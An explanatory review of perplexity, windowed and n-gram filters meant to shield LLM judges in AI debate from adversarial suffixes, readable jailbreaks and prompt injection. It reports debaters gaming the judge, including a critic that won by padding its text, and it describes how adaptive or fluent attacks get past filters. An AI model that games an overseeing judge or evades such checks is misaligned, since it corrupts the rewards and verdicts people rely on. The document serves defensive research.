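# Perplexity and fluency filters for protecting LLM judges in AI debate

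## How a debate judge can be misled by a string, and what a perplexity filter measures

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check unaided. Two systems argue over a question in front of a judge, whose verdict is their training reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see the question, commit to an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which has to be tested in each setting. If the assumption holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can reach the right verdict on questions it could not have answered alone.

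In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate with a human judge. People are slow and expensive, so they suggested training a model to predict the person's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than conducting one. Some later experiments use no human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as both a generator, which writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. A smaller, weaker language model, kept frozen throughout, judged each debate by voting eight times. The generator's reward, r, was its share of the votes, and the critic received 1 − r, so six votes out of eight for the generator gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

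Training against a large language model (LLM) judge of this kind reinforces whatever raises the votes, without a separate check that it was an argument.

Irving and colleagues wrote that debate "does not address other safety concerns such as robustness to adversarial examples" (inputs built to make a model err), and they expected other methods to run alongside it. Their theory shows that, with optimal play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle a much larger class of problems than it could alone. But it assumes that this limited judge never makes mistakes, so it does not cover adversarial examples either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with showing that systematic errors in the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and still lists preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

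In a toy experiment in the 2018 paper, players trying to win a debate found the judge's weak spots. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the classifier got only 59.4% right when given random pixels. The successful lies clustered on a few confusions, such as passing off a 4 as a 9, while the classifier's errors on random pixels looked more scattered. Irving and colleagues suspected that the lies clustered because players could reveal only nonzero pixels.

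The paper also discusses attacks on a human judge. Irving and colleagues thought it unlikely that one short sentence could hijack a human mind, so they proposed keeping statements short and letting the opponent win by pointing out the attempt. We would need further evidence to assume that either protection works for a model. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested its defences against strings of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is about the length of a sentence. An opponent can point out a line of gibberish, but the judge processes the gibberish together with the complaint, and we would have to measure which influences it more.

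### Three kinds of misleading text

A debater could try to win undeservedly by adding an optimised suffix to the end of an otherwise normal argument. The suffix is an adversarial string, meaning text that changes a model's output without giving a reason for the change. An automated search builds it token by token, and it usually reads as nonsense. Researchers built the first perplexity filters to defend against suffixes used as jailbreaks, which make a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have since misled judges with similar strings.

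A short, ordinary string can also mislead the judge. It might be a stock phrase that opens many good answers, and a person would barely notice it. If the judge has learned to associate the phrase with correct work, the phrase can make it more likely to accept an answer, even though it adds no information about the question.

A persuasive false argument offers reasons, but bad ones. Debate is meant to deal with such arguments by letting an opponent reply, but the reply helps only when the judge recognises the flaw it exposes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies this problem by adding rhetorical strategies to one side of debates with known correct answers. An LLM adjudicator screened the candidate debates, and the experimenters kept only those in which the added rhetoric shifted its judgment towards the intended side. Because the rhetoric worked on that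 model in every debate they kept, the set does not provide an estimate of how often such rhetoric works.

Some real cases are hard to classify. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of the critic's text in preliminary runs, its critiques grew until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Every sentence in such a critique might be a readable objection, but the advantage would still come from the length. "Fluent manipulation" is a convenient name for all the readable material, from stock phrases to false proofs.

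### What the filter computes

A perplexity filter reads a text before the judge does and rejects it if a language model finds it too improbable. The language model that supplies the probabilities is the reference model. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, so one can look up how much probability it gave to the token that did come. For a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n, the log-perplexity is

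log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1})

where the sum runs over all n tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.7 nats, a token at one in twenty costs 3, and a token at one in 22,000 costs 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average. A text that averages 3 nats has a perplexity of about 20, as if the model had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens at every step. That is a realistic figure for edited prose: Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports 19.44 for the large version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a standard test set of Wikipedia text.

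The filter flags a text if its log-perplexity is at or above a threshold, T, and passes it otherwise. The detection rate is the share of manipulated texts that the filter flags, and the filter false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering T can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a detection rate means little without the filter false positive rate at the same T.

(Work on judges often uses "false positive rate" for something else, the share of incorrect answers that a judge accepts. The term for that here is the wrong-answer acceptance rate.)

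Experimenters choose T in different ways. Jain and colleagues set it to the highest perplexity found in a set of harmful requests without suffixes, so the false positive rate on that set is zero. Their filter still flagged some ordinary instructions from another set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on clean emails. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rate within 5% on answers from an unmanipulated model. Each rate describes only the clean texts used to measure it, none of which were debate transcripts.

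Even with a 5% false positive rate, most flags can be mistakes when manipulation is rare. Suppose ten arguments in a thousand carry a suffix and the filter flags nine of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 clean arguments, so more than four in five of its flags are mistakes.

### Improbable text and misleading text

The perplexity formula does not include the judge, the question or the truth of the text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of about 137 for "This film is good", about 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd", which contains a typing error. The error raises the perplexity almost eightfold without changing the meaning, whereas replacing "good" with "bad" reverses the meaning and less than doubles it. A filter with a threshold between 237 and 1,045 would therefore block the typing error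 and let both opinions through.

Misleading text is harder to detect by perplexity in debate because the debaters are language models. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a similar reference model will usually assign high probability to a false argument in the debater's own words. A short ordinary string is common text almost by definition. Of the three kinds of misleading text, only the optimised suffix has a built-in reason to have high perplexity. The search that produces it selects tokens for their effect on the target model, and unless the search also rewards fluency, the result is usually a sequence nobody would write.

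Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts. Optimised suffixes raised perplexity to very high levels, but jailbreaks written by hand scored like regular text. Some harmless prompts scored up to ten times as high as the attacks. High scores occurred in single words and short phrases, especially those containing program code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or languages other than English. The debaters in Kenton and colleagues' work argue about mathematics, so a filter in front of their judge would face honest text of a kind that can score high.

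The score also depends on which model does the predicting. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 for every prompt, whereas Jain and colleagues used each chat model under attack to score its own input. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to LLM-based perplexity partly because its values are not comparable across LLMs. One reason is that perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, and models split text into tokens differently.

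Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. Hugging Face's figure of 19.44 comes from splitting the test text into separate blocks, so the model has no context at the start of each one. When the blocks overlap, giving the model more context, the perplexity falls to 16.44 for the same model and text. Anyone using a perplexity filter in a debate has to decide whether to give the reference model the argument alone or also the question and the earlier turns. A rebuttal that repeats an opponent's equation is much easier to predict when the model has the opponent's turn, so a threshold tuned for one setup has to be retuned for the other.

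### Short strings in long arguments

Averaging perplexity over a whole text can hide a short, improbable string, and this matters more in debate than it did for jailbreaks. A 200-token argument is roughly as long as a 150-word critique, the longest limit that Kenton and colleagues report as effective. If the argument averages 3 nats per token, its perplexity is about 20. Adding ten tokens that average 10 nats each brings the total to 200 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 700 nats over 210 tokens, or 3.33 nats per token, which raises the perplexity to only about 28. The ten added tokens alone have a perplexity of about 22,000.

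A perplexity of 28 is unremarkable, and a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag a lot of honest writing. The sentence about the good film scored nearly five times as high, and in Hugging Face's example, changing the context alone shifted the perplexity of a clean text by three points.

The effect follows a simple rule. If an argument of n tokens averages a nats, and a suffix of k tokens averages b nats, the log-perplexity of the combined text is a + (b − a) × k/(n + k). The suffix counts only in proportion to its share of the text. With the same ten-token suffix and the same 3-nat prose, the length of the argument alone decides how visible the suffix is:

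| Tokens before the suffix | Average over the whole text (nats) | Perplexity of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.33 | 207 |
| 60 | 4.00 | 55 |
| 200 | 3.33 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 22 |

The 20-token row resembles a jailbreak prompt, with one sentence of request followed by the suffix, and a whole-text filter has a fair chance of catching it. At 1,000 tokens, the suffix barely changes the average. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and rebuttals but not of the generator's solution, so in a debate like theirs a whole-text filter would be weakest on the solution.

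Windowed perplexity is the usual remedy. The filter averages over short stretches of the text and compares the highest average with the threshold. Jain and colleagues used windows of ten tokens. In the example, a window that covers exactly the suffix averages 10 nats, however long the argument before it is.

The window has to match the suffix in length and position, though. A twenty-token window over the same suffix also includes ten tokens of ordinary prose and averages 6.5 nats, a perplexity of about 665. A ten-token window that is half prose and half suffix gives the same figure. Both are still well above the background perplexity of 20, but the margin is smaller by a factor of more than thirty than with an exact match, and clean text also has local peaks.

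Those peaks are a drawback of windowing. Because the filter uses the highest of many averages, a clean argument has many chances to be flagged, and a longer one has more. If each clean window had a 0.25% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would wrongly flag about 5% of clean 20-window arguments and about 22% of clean 100-window arguments. Neighbouring stretches of real text are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but a threshold set on short prompts or emails is likely to be too strict for long arguments.

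Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested how well windowed perplexity detects manipulated prompts when whole-text perplexity carries no information. They collected 1,012 jailbreak prompts with optimised suffixes, many from methods that aim for fluent text, and chose 1,012 clean prompts so that the overall perplexities of the two groups roughly matched. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Whole-text perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 across six reference models, as expected from the matching, so this result doesn't show how such a filter would do on natural traffic. Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts, because many of the suffixes still produced local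 spikes even where the text as a whole looked normal.

The best window length was one token for two of the models, ten for three and fifteen for one. Twenty-token windows consistently did worse because they averaged the suffix with the harmless text around it. The quoted range uses the best length for each model, which a filter's operator would have to choose in advance.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also tested a method without a window. It keeps a running total that rises when a token scores above a baseline and falls when one scores below it, but never drops below zero. A sustained run of unusual tokens therefore builds up the total, while the effect of an isolated one fades. They mainly apply the method to entropy, the reference model's uncertainty about the next token, but they also tested it on the negative log-probabilities behind perplexity. With Llama 2 7B as the reference model, the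 log-probability version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct) of 0.87, against 0.74 for the best window. The suffixes in this test were all at the end of user prompts. In a mathematical debate, a long stretch of algebra from an honest debater could also raise the total.

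## The first perplexity filters, built against jailbreak suffixes

Perplexity filters for chat models date from the late summer of 2023. Zou and colleagues had recently published an automated search for jailbreak suffixes, and suffixes found using openly available models also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Alon and Kamfonas in August, and Jain and colleagues in September, showed that a language model assigns such suffixes low probability. Much of the later work has focused on reducing the false alarms both groups encountered, or on catching attacks that read normally.

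### What the plain and windowed filters caught

Jain and colleagues added 20-token suffixes to harmful requests and sent them to five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. The suffixes came from a search that used two of these models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and the attacks succeeded on them 79% and 96% of the time, respectively. The same suffixes also worked on Falcon-Instruct (70%), but rarely on MPT-Chat (12%) or ChatGLM (4%).

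Both thresholds came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with no suffixes added. The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any whole request, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any ten-token chunk. Choosing thresholds this way requires no examples of attacks. It also means that a harmful request with no suffix passes, because the filter detects only improbable text, so the chat model has to refuse the request.

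The plain filter missed 1% of the attacked prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter missed none. The filters did just as well on models that the suffixes rarely jailbroke, because perplexity does not depend on whether a suffix works.

To measure the cost, Jain and colleagues ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. On average, about 94% of the prompts passed the plain filter and 91% passed the windowed one. The filter false positive rates varied a good deal between models:

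| Model | Clean prompts flagged by the plain filter | Clean prompts flagged by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

On ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, the windowed filter let slightly more prompts through than the other filter, which can happen because each has its own threshold. One likely reason for the false alarms is that AdvBench requests are short, conventional English sentences. Even the most improbable of them is fairly ordinary compared with the range of things people ask a chatbot to do.

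Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed", because a service that refused one harmless request in ten would be untenable. They saw more promise in sending flagged prompts to a second defence, such as paraphrasing, in which another model rewrites the prompt and usually drops the suffix. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix, and on Guanaco from 96% to 33%, against 31% with no suffix. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10 to 15%, but a system that paraphrased only flagged prompts would have this loss on only about a tenth of harmless prompts. In a debate, the judge would still see a paraphrased version of a wrongly flagged argument, though paraphrasing may invalidate a proof.

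### Low perplexity against attack strength

Those detection rates come from suffixes built without regard for the filter. An adaptive attacker would look for a suffix that both works and has low perplexity. The history of image recognition gave little reason to expect a filter to withstand such an attack. Jain and colleagues recount that researchers had broken the detectors proposed for image classifiers, even in cases where the detector's details were secret.

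They therefore added low perplexity as a second goal of the search and varied its weight. As the weight rose, the models soon answered fewer harmful requests with the suffixes than without them. At the highest weight before that happened, the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

Even at that weight, the attack lost most of its effectiveness. The paper describes it at one point as about as effective as using no suffix, but elsewhere reports an average success rate of 32% for 20-token suffixes, and 52% for the most effective of the three lengths tested. Without a suffix, Vicuna answered 5% of harmful requests and Guanaco 31%, so some suffixes evidently still made the models more likely to comply.

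The windowed filter let through between 17% and 32% of the suffixes, depending on their length. An attacker needs a suffix that both passes the filter and works, and the share that did both could be anywhere from zero to the pass rate. If the suffixes with the lowest perplexity also tended to be the weakest, as the falling success rates suggest, that share would be near zero.

In 2023, the best available search could not easily make a jailbreak suffix both effective and probable, which helped a windowed filter more than a plain one. Jain and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the search method. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels smoothly but has to swap text tokens one for another, and assessing each swap takes many model evaluations. Their experiments used at most 513,000 evaluations. The failed searches show only that this method did not find effective, probable suffixes within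 that limit, not that such suffixes are rare. Jain and colleagues thought text optimisers might improve quickly and overcome this weakness, but they also allowed that this might not happen.

Three later optimisation methods were designed to keep their text fluent. They produced 612 of the 1,012 attacks in the benchmark by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, and the whole-text perplexities of those attacks overlap those of ordinary prompts. The benchmark measures detection, not how much effectiveness the attacks lost by staying fluent. But a defender can no longer assume that an optimised suffix will raise the perplexity of the whole prompt.

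The size of the trade-off probably also depends on the target. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal training, while a string aimed at a judge may only need to change a close decision. A weaker attack could be enough for that, which could let the string be more fluent. The 2023 experiments did not test this.

### Perplexity and length together

Alon and Kamfonas tested a much wider range of clean text. They generated 1,407 attack prompts with Zou and colleagues' search method and collected 79 human-written jailbreaks. They compared these with about 175,000 clean prompts, including questions with reference passages, instructions, code-search requests and people's messages to GPT-4. Attacks made up less than 1% of the total.

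Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them exceeded 200 after Alon and Kamfonas excluded some that still contained only the search's harmless starting text. Very short clean prompts could score even higher, because the reference model has no context for predicting a one-word reply that would make sense to someone who had read the conversation.

They measured performance with the F2 score, a combined measure that punishes missed attacks more than false alarms. In terms of counts it is

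F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

so one missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. The best single threshold turned out to be a perplexity of about 1,000, which scored 87.2% on the test set. A threshold of 400 scored 83.3%. Leaving out the human-written jailbreaks raised the two scores to 91.6% and 87.0%.

Alon and Kamfonas considered false positives a significant problem for a threshold on perplexity alone, and their F2 scores give a rough estimate of how many there were. The test set contained some 26,000 clean prompts and 359 machine-made attacks. The threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, so it can have flagged at most about 270 clean prompts, or 1% of them. Jain and colleagues found far higher rates, but on different clean text and with different thresholds. Even at 1%, more than two in five flags could have been wrong, because the set contained so few attacks.

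Their remedy was to add prompt length. A machine-made attack consists of a request plus a long suffix, so it is improbable and fairly long, whereas the most improbable clean prompts tend to be short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on only perplexity and token count, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. It scored 94.2% on the test set, and 99.1% without the human-written jailbreaks.

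The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. The paper's text attributes every miss to the human-written prompts, but its table lists four machine-made misses, and the table's counts fit the reported scores. Judging from those scores, the classifier seems to have raised only about one false alarm in the whole test set. For machine-made suffixes in this kind of traffic, it came close to solving the problem left by the bare threshold.

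However, the solution depends on the lengths in the training data. A classifier trained on attacks that follow short requests learns the combinations of perplexity and length typical of those attacks. Attacked arguments in a debate would have different combinations, because a long text dilutes the suffix's effect on perplexity. Their values might match those of clean arguments, in which case retraining could not separate the two groups.

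### Jailbreaks that people can read

The 23 misses are expected, since hand-written jailbreaks have perplexity similar to regular text. Twenty-three is a small sample, but later work found the same. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, most of which used role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. A perplexity filter with a ten-token window flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

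Pratap and colleagues present this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records cover only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of five thresholds and six target models. With the filter in place, the average attack success rate across the six models fell from 13.3% to 11.5%, and on one model it fell from 24% to 11%. The filter never fired, so it cannot have caused either drop, and differences of that size can arise from noise between runs.

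Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, that perplexity detection works only against attacks whose unreadable suffixes raise perplexity.

### From thresholds to trained recognisers

Commercial software has since adopted the method. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for part of the NeMo Guardrails library, describes a filter that uses the large version of GPT-2. For inputs of more than 20 words, it scores the beginning and the end separately, so that the text in between cannot dilute a suffix's score. NVIDIA reports that the filter catches 49 of 50 optimised attacks and flags only 0.04% of clean prompts.

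The first figure follows from how NVIDIA set the threshold. It ranked the 50 attacks by perplexity and used the second-lowest value, which guarantees that the filter detects 49 of them. Jain and colleagues had set theirs at the top of the clean requests' perplexity range. NVIDIA's choice of a threshold near the bottom of the attacks' range helps explain the very low false positive rate, but it makes it easier for a moderately improbable suffix to pass. NVIDIA also warns that the filter is for English and will flag significantly more clean text in other languages or in code.

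The same library offers a second rule, which divides an input's length by its perplexity and flags high values. It is meant to catch wordy jailbreaks, so it flags long, predictable text. At the default setting, it catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of clean prompts. Honest debate arguments are also usually long and predictable, so the rule would need at least a new threshold to filter a judge's inputs.

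Other researchers have tried to find the suffix within the text, which would let a system remove it and keep the rest. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes to label individual tokens, taking their neighbours into account. Alshaalan and Rodrigues checked where their running-total detector raised alarms. With Llama 2 7B as the reference model, 80% fell inside a suffix and 20% on clean prompts. For windowed perplexity, only 17 to 46% fell entirely inside the suffix. Many others began in the harmless text just before it, and 34 to 45% of alarms were on clean prompts. Half of the prompts in the test were clean.

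In *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) dropped perplexity. Earlier research had shown that a language model can learn to write working suffixes. They reasoned that suffixes must therefore have recognisable features that another model can learn to spot. Their system first splits a prompt into pieces of roughly sentence length. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, then labels each piece as clean or as part of a suffix. A few hand-written rules correct likely mistakes, and the system deletes whatever is still labelled as suffix before the prompt reaches the chat model. It can raise a warning instead of deleting the text.

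They trained the classifier on about 419,000 known suffixes paired with ordinary instructions, and it reached an F1 score of 98.4% on held-out pairs. They then attacked chat models with 20 suffixes per harmful request, counting the attack as a success if any of the 20 worked. Filtering cut the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 81.1% to 1.8%, or from 93.1% to 4.0% when a newer generator produced the suffixes. On GPT-4 it fell from 18.4% to 3.9%. On GPT-3.5 it fell from 92.1% to only 16.9%, so the abstract's claim that success falls below 4% doesn't hold for every model tested.

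In one failure on GPT-3.5, the system removed most of a suffix but left two ordinary words, which were enough for the jailbreak to succeed. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's poor alignment, which is fair, but a debate judge could have its own weaknesses to short, readable fragments.

They also tested two of other researchers' techniques for getting past perplexity filters. On a sample of 50 requests to GPT-3.5, the techniques succeeded about 80% of the time without the new filter and 16 to 18% of the time with it. A trained filter can therefore catch some attacks that a perplexity threshold misses, because it responds to features of a suffix other than its average improbability.

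Deleting text can also damage clean prompts. On a test of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, filtering changed the models' scores by no more than 1.5%, sometimes for the better. Scores fell further on two tests of common-sense sentence completion, by 3.0 and 3.4% on one and by 3.9 and 5.1% on the other. Khachaturov and Mullins regard the effect as minimal, though they acknowledge that unusual phrasing in clean text may trigger the classifier. Deletions do more harm in a debate, because removing a single step can invalidate a correct proof.

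These results give limited evidence about other settings, for two reasons. The attacks in the main test came from the same family of suffix generators as the training data, so the low success rates show how well the classifier recognises suffixes similar to those it was trained on. Khachaturov and Mullins also did not test a search that took the classifier into account, although Jain and colleagues had done this for perplexity.

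The other feature is one of the correcting rules, which by default clears a flagged piece if the pieces on both sides of it are clean, because a suffix normally comes at the end of a prompt. In a debate transcript, a suffix at the end of one debater's turn can be followed by the opponent's reply, so the rule could clear it. Anyone using such a filter on debates would have to run it on each turn separately, before joining the turns for the judge.

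## Two later tests: text retrieved by Gemini, and an n-gram fluency limit

An assistant that summarises a user's email reads text written by strangers. A stranger can plant an instruction in a message, such as one to send the user's passport number to an outside address, and the assistant may follow it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter as one of several defences for Google's Gemini models.

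The filter in the Gemini tests scored only the text an outsider could have written, such as the retrieved email, and not the system's instructions, the earlier conversation or the user's request. The equivalent in a debate would be to score each debater's turn separately. In both cases the operator knows who wrote each passage, so the filter doesn't have to find the suspicious part of a long prompt. Scoring these passages separately also keeps trusted text, which in the Gemini tests included conversations of up to ten turns, from diluting a suffix's effect on the score.

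A debater's turn may be longer than a typical email, though. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) deals with false or manipulated documents planted where a question-answering system will retrieve them. Scoring each retrieved text as a whole proved ineffective, even when nothing else was scored with it. The proposed defence splits each text in two and checks both the difference in perplexity between the halves and the higher of the two scores.

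### What the Gemini filter caught

Shi and colleagues ran the filter against three automated attacks. One of them, Beam Search, takes a readable instruction and adds a tail of unreadable tokens, so it produces something close to an optimised suffix. In the other two, Actor Critic and TAP (short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a language model writes and revises the instruction in ordinary language. The detection rates on Gemini 1.5 were:

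| Model attacked | Beam Search strings flagged | Filter false positive rate for Beam Search | Actor Critic and TAP strings flagged, at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with strings built on Gemma 2 | 90% | 0.56% | not reported |

(Gemma 2 is a Google model with openly available weights.)

The results differ between attacks because each attack produces its text differently. Only the Beam Search tail was selected without regard to fluency. An instruction written by a language model can seem bossy, strange and plainly malicious to a human reader and still contain no improbable stretch of text.

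The differences between the rows of the table mean less, because they depend on the strings found for each model, and there seem to have been few of them. The report elsewhere gives the Gemini 1.5 Pro figure as 68.75%, which would match 11 detections out of 16. With numbers that small, one or two strings could account for the gap between Flash and Pro.

Shi and colleagues got the best results with windows of 20 tokens, which flagged 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Jain and colleagues had chosen windows of 10, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues consistently found 20 too long. The unreadable tails printed in the Gemini report are roughly 20 words or longer, so the longer window may have fitted them better.

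### The string that gets through

The results on Gemini 2.0 are much less favourable than a detection rate of 70 or 80% suggests. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate and measured how often the best string from each attack succeeded despite the filter. The best Beam Search string succeeded in 97.8% of test conversations, against 98.6% with no defence. The best TAP string succeeded in 99.8%, against 100% with no defence.

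These numbers are compatible with a high detection rate because the filter sees only the email. The same email gets the same score in every conversation, so a given string always passes or never does. Suppose an attacker has 16 strings and the filter flags 11. If one of the remaining five works nearly every time, the attacker can use it and succeed almost as often as without the filter. For a judge whose verdicts serve as training rewards, the success rate of the best surviving string is arguably more relevant than the detection rate, because training would reinforce whatever passed the filter and won.

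The best Actor Critic string succeeded 65.4% of the time with the filter in place, down from 96.8% without it. This drop is hard to attribute to the filter, because the filter had flagged none of the Actor Critic strings on Gemini 1.5 and the researchers expected it to help only against Beam Search. The best strings in the two conditions also came from searches of very different lengths, so they were probably different strings.

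Shi and colleagues then ran adaptive versions of the attacks, with the filter active during the search. Across all eight defences and three attacks, the adaptive version did at least as well as the original in 16 of 24 combinations. But against the perplexity filter, adapting helped only Actor Critic, which rose to 75%, while Beam Search fell to 68% and TAP to 62.4%.

The researchers suspect that a defended model gives the search poor feedback, so the search fails to find strings that would beat the defence even though they exist. Such strings do exist for this filter, because strings built without it were able to beat it. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter is secure.

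The strongest defence overall was a classifier that checked whether Gemini's next action made sense given the user's request, without taking the email as input. The best adaptive strings succeeded against it at most 3% of the time. Sending a passport number, for example, is an odd response to a request for a summary. A debate judge's verdict gives no such clue, because either verdict is a sensible response to being asked who won, and the judge can't decide without reading the arguments.

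The other defence was to train the model on examples of attacks, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. New adaptive attacks on that model gave these success rates:

| Attack and setting | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

Training nearly eliminated the unreadable attack, but the readable one kept much of its effect. The perplexity filter divides attacks the same way. If a judge trained on known attacks behaved like Gemini 2.5, the filter would mostly remove strings that no longer worked on it, but this would need to be tested for each judge.

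### Honest text that a language model finds improbable

Shi and colleagues warn that code, URLs and mathematics have high perplexity and could cause many false positives. They doubt that a single threshold and window length would suit every topic. They measured their false positive rates on emails, not mathematics.

Mathematics scores high partly because a reference model can't always do the calculation. Suppose an honest debater writes a correct three-digit result as a single token. If the reference model can't calculate it and spreads its probability evenly over a thousand possibilities, the correct result gets a probability of 0.001, or a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Any of the wrong results would get the same score. A window with many such numbers can therefore look as improbable as an attack. URLs have a similar problem because much of an address may be an arbitrary string of letters and digits.

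Other kinds of ordinary writing can also score high. Alshaalan and Rodrigues list technical documentation, specialist jargon and text in several languages, all of which could appear in a debate between expert systems.

In some settings, manipulated text has lower perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies planted documents that degrade a question-answering system's answers, and measures their perplexity with Llama 2 7B. On a collection of financial texts, clean passages averaged 20.1 (standard deviation 13.9) and manipulated ones averaged 11.4 (standard deviation 1.9). Even a manipulated passage three standard deviations above the manipulated average would score about 17, which is below the clean average.

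The AUROC on that collection was 0.197, so a randomly chosen manipulated passage had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one only about one time in five. A normal filter, which rejects high-perplexity text, would have missed all the attacks, and any passages it removed would have been genuine. Reversing the rule to reject very predictable text would catch more attacks, but the paper warns that it would also penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. The result also depended heavily on the subject. On two collections of general-knowledge questions, the AUROCs were 0.548 and 0.760.

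*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found the same reversal in posts like those people leave on websites. The manipulated posts were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter would have removed the genuine posts and kept the manipulated ones. GPT-2 perplexity and two related detectors all had AUROCs below 0.68.

Neither experiment involved a debate, and two debaters trained from the same model would differ less in style than a language model and an internet commenter. But the debaters would often have to write different kinds of text. A debater defending a correct proof may need to show the algebra, while an opponent raising a false objection can write in fluent, general prose. A perplexity filter could then put the honest debater at a disadvantage.

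### Counting word pairs instead of asking a model

All the filters described so far take their probabilities from a neural language model, whose predictions are hard to trace to a cause. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, by Boreiko and colleagues (2024, revised in 2025), instead uses counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The paper relies on bigrams, or pairs of tokens, counted in a trillion-token collection of text.

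The probability of a token then depends only on the token just before it:

p(x_i | x_{i−1}) = (times x_{i−1} is followed by x_i) / (times x_{i−1} occurs)

Suppose that "of" occurs a million times in the collection and "the" follows it 200,000 times. The pair has a probability of 0.2, so its surprisal, the negative log of that probability, is 1.6 nats. If "marmalade" follows "of" five times, that pair has a probability of 1 in 200,000 and a surprisal of 12.2 nats. A pair that never occurs would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so bigram models normally adjust the counts slightly to keep every probability above zero.

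The rest of the calculation is windowed perplexity as before, with windows of eight tokens. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of clean text passed, a filter false positive rate of 0.1%. (The paper calls the 99.9% a true positive rate, which in most detection work means the share of attacks caught.) Setting the limit required no examples of attacks, as with the threshold that Jain and colleagues used.

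The n-gram limit was meant more for comparing attacks fairly than for use in a product. Researchers had been reporting success rates for jailbreaks that ranged from plain English to gibberish, and a high rate means less if a simple check would block the text. Bigram counts don't depend on the target model, so every attack on every model has to meet the same standard. Under a limit based on each target's own perplexity, the same suffix might be allowed against one model and forbidden against another. The counts also make a rejection easy to explain, since anyone can look up which pairs in the window were rare.

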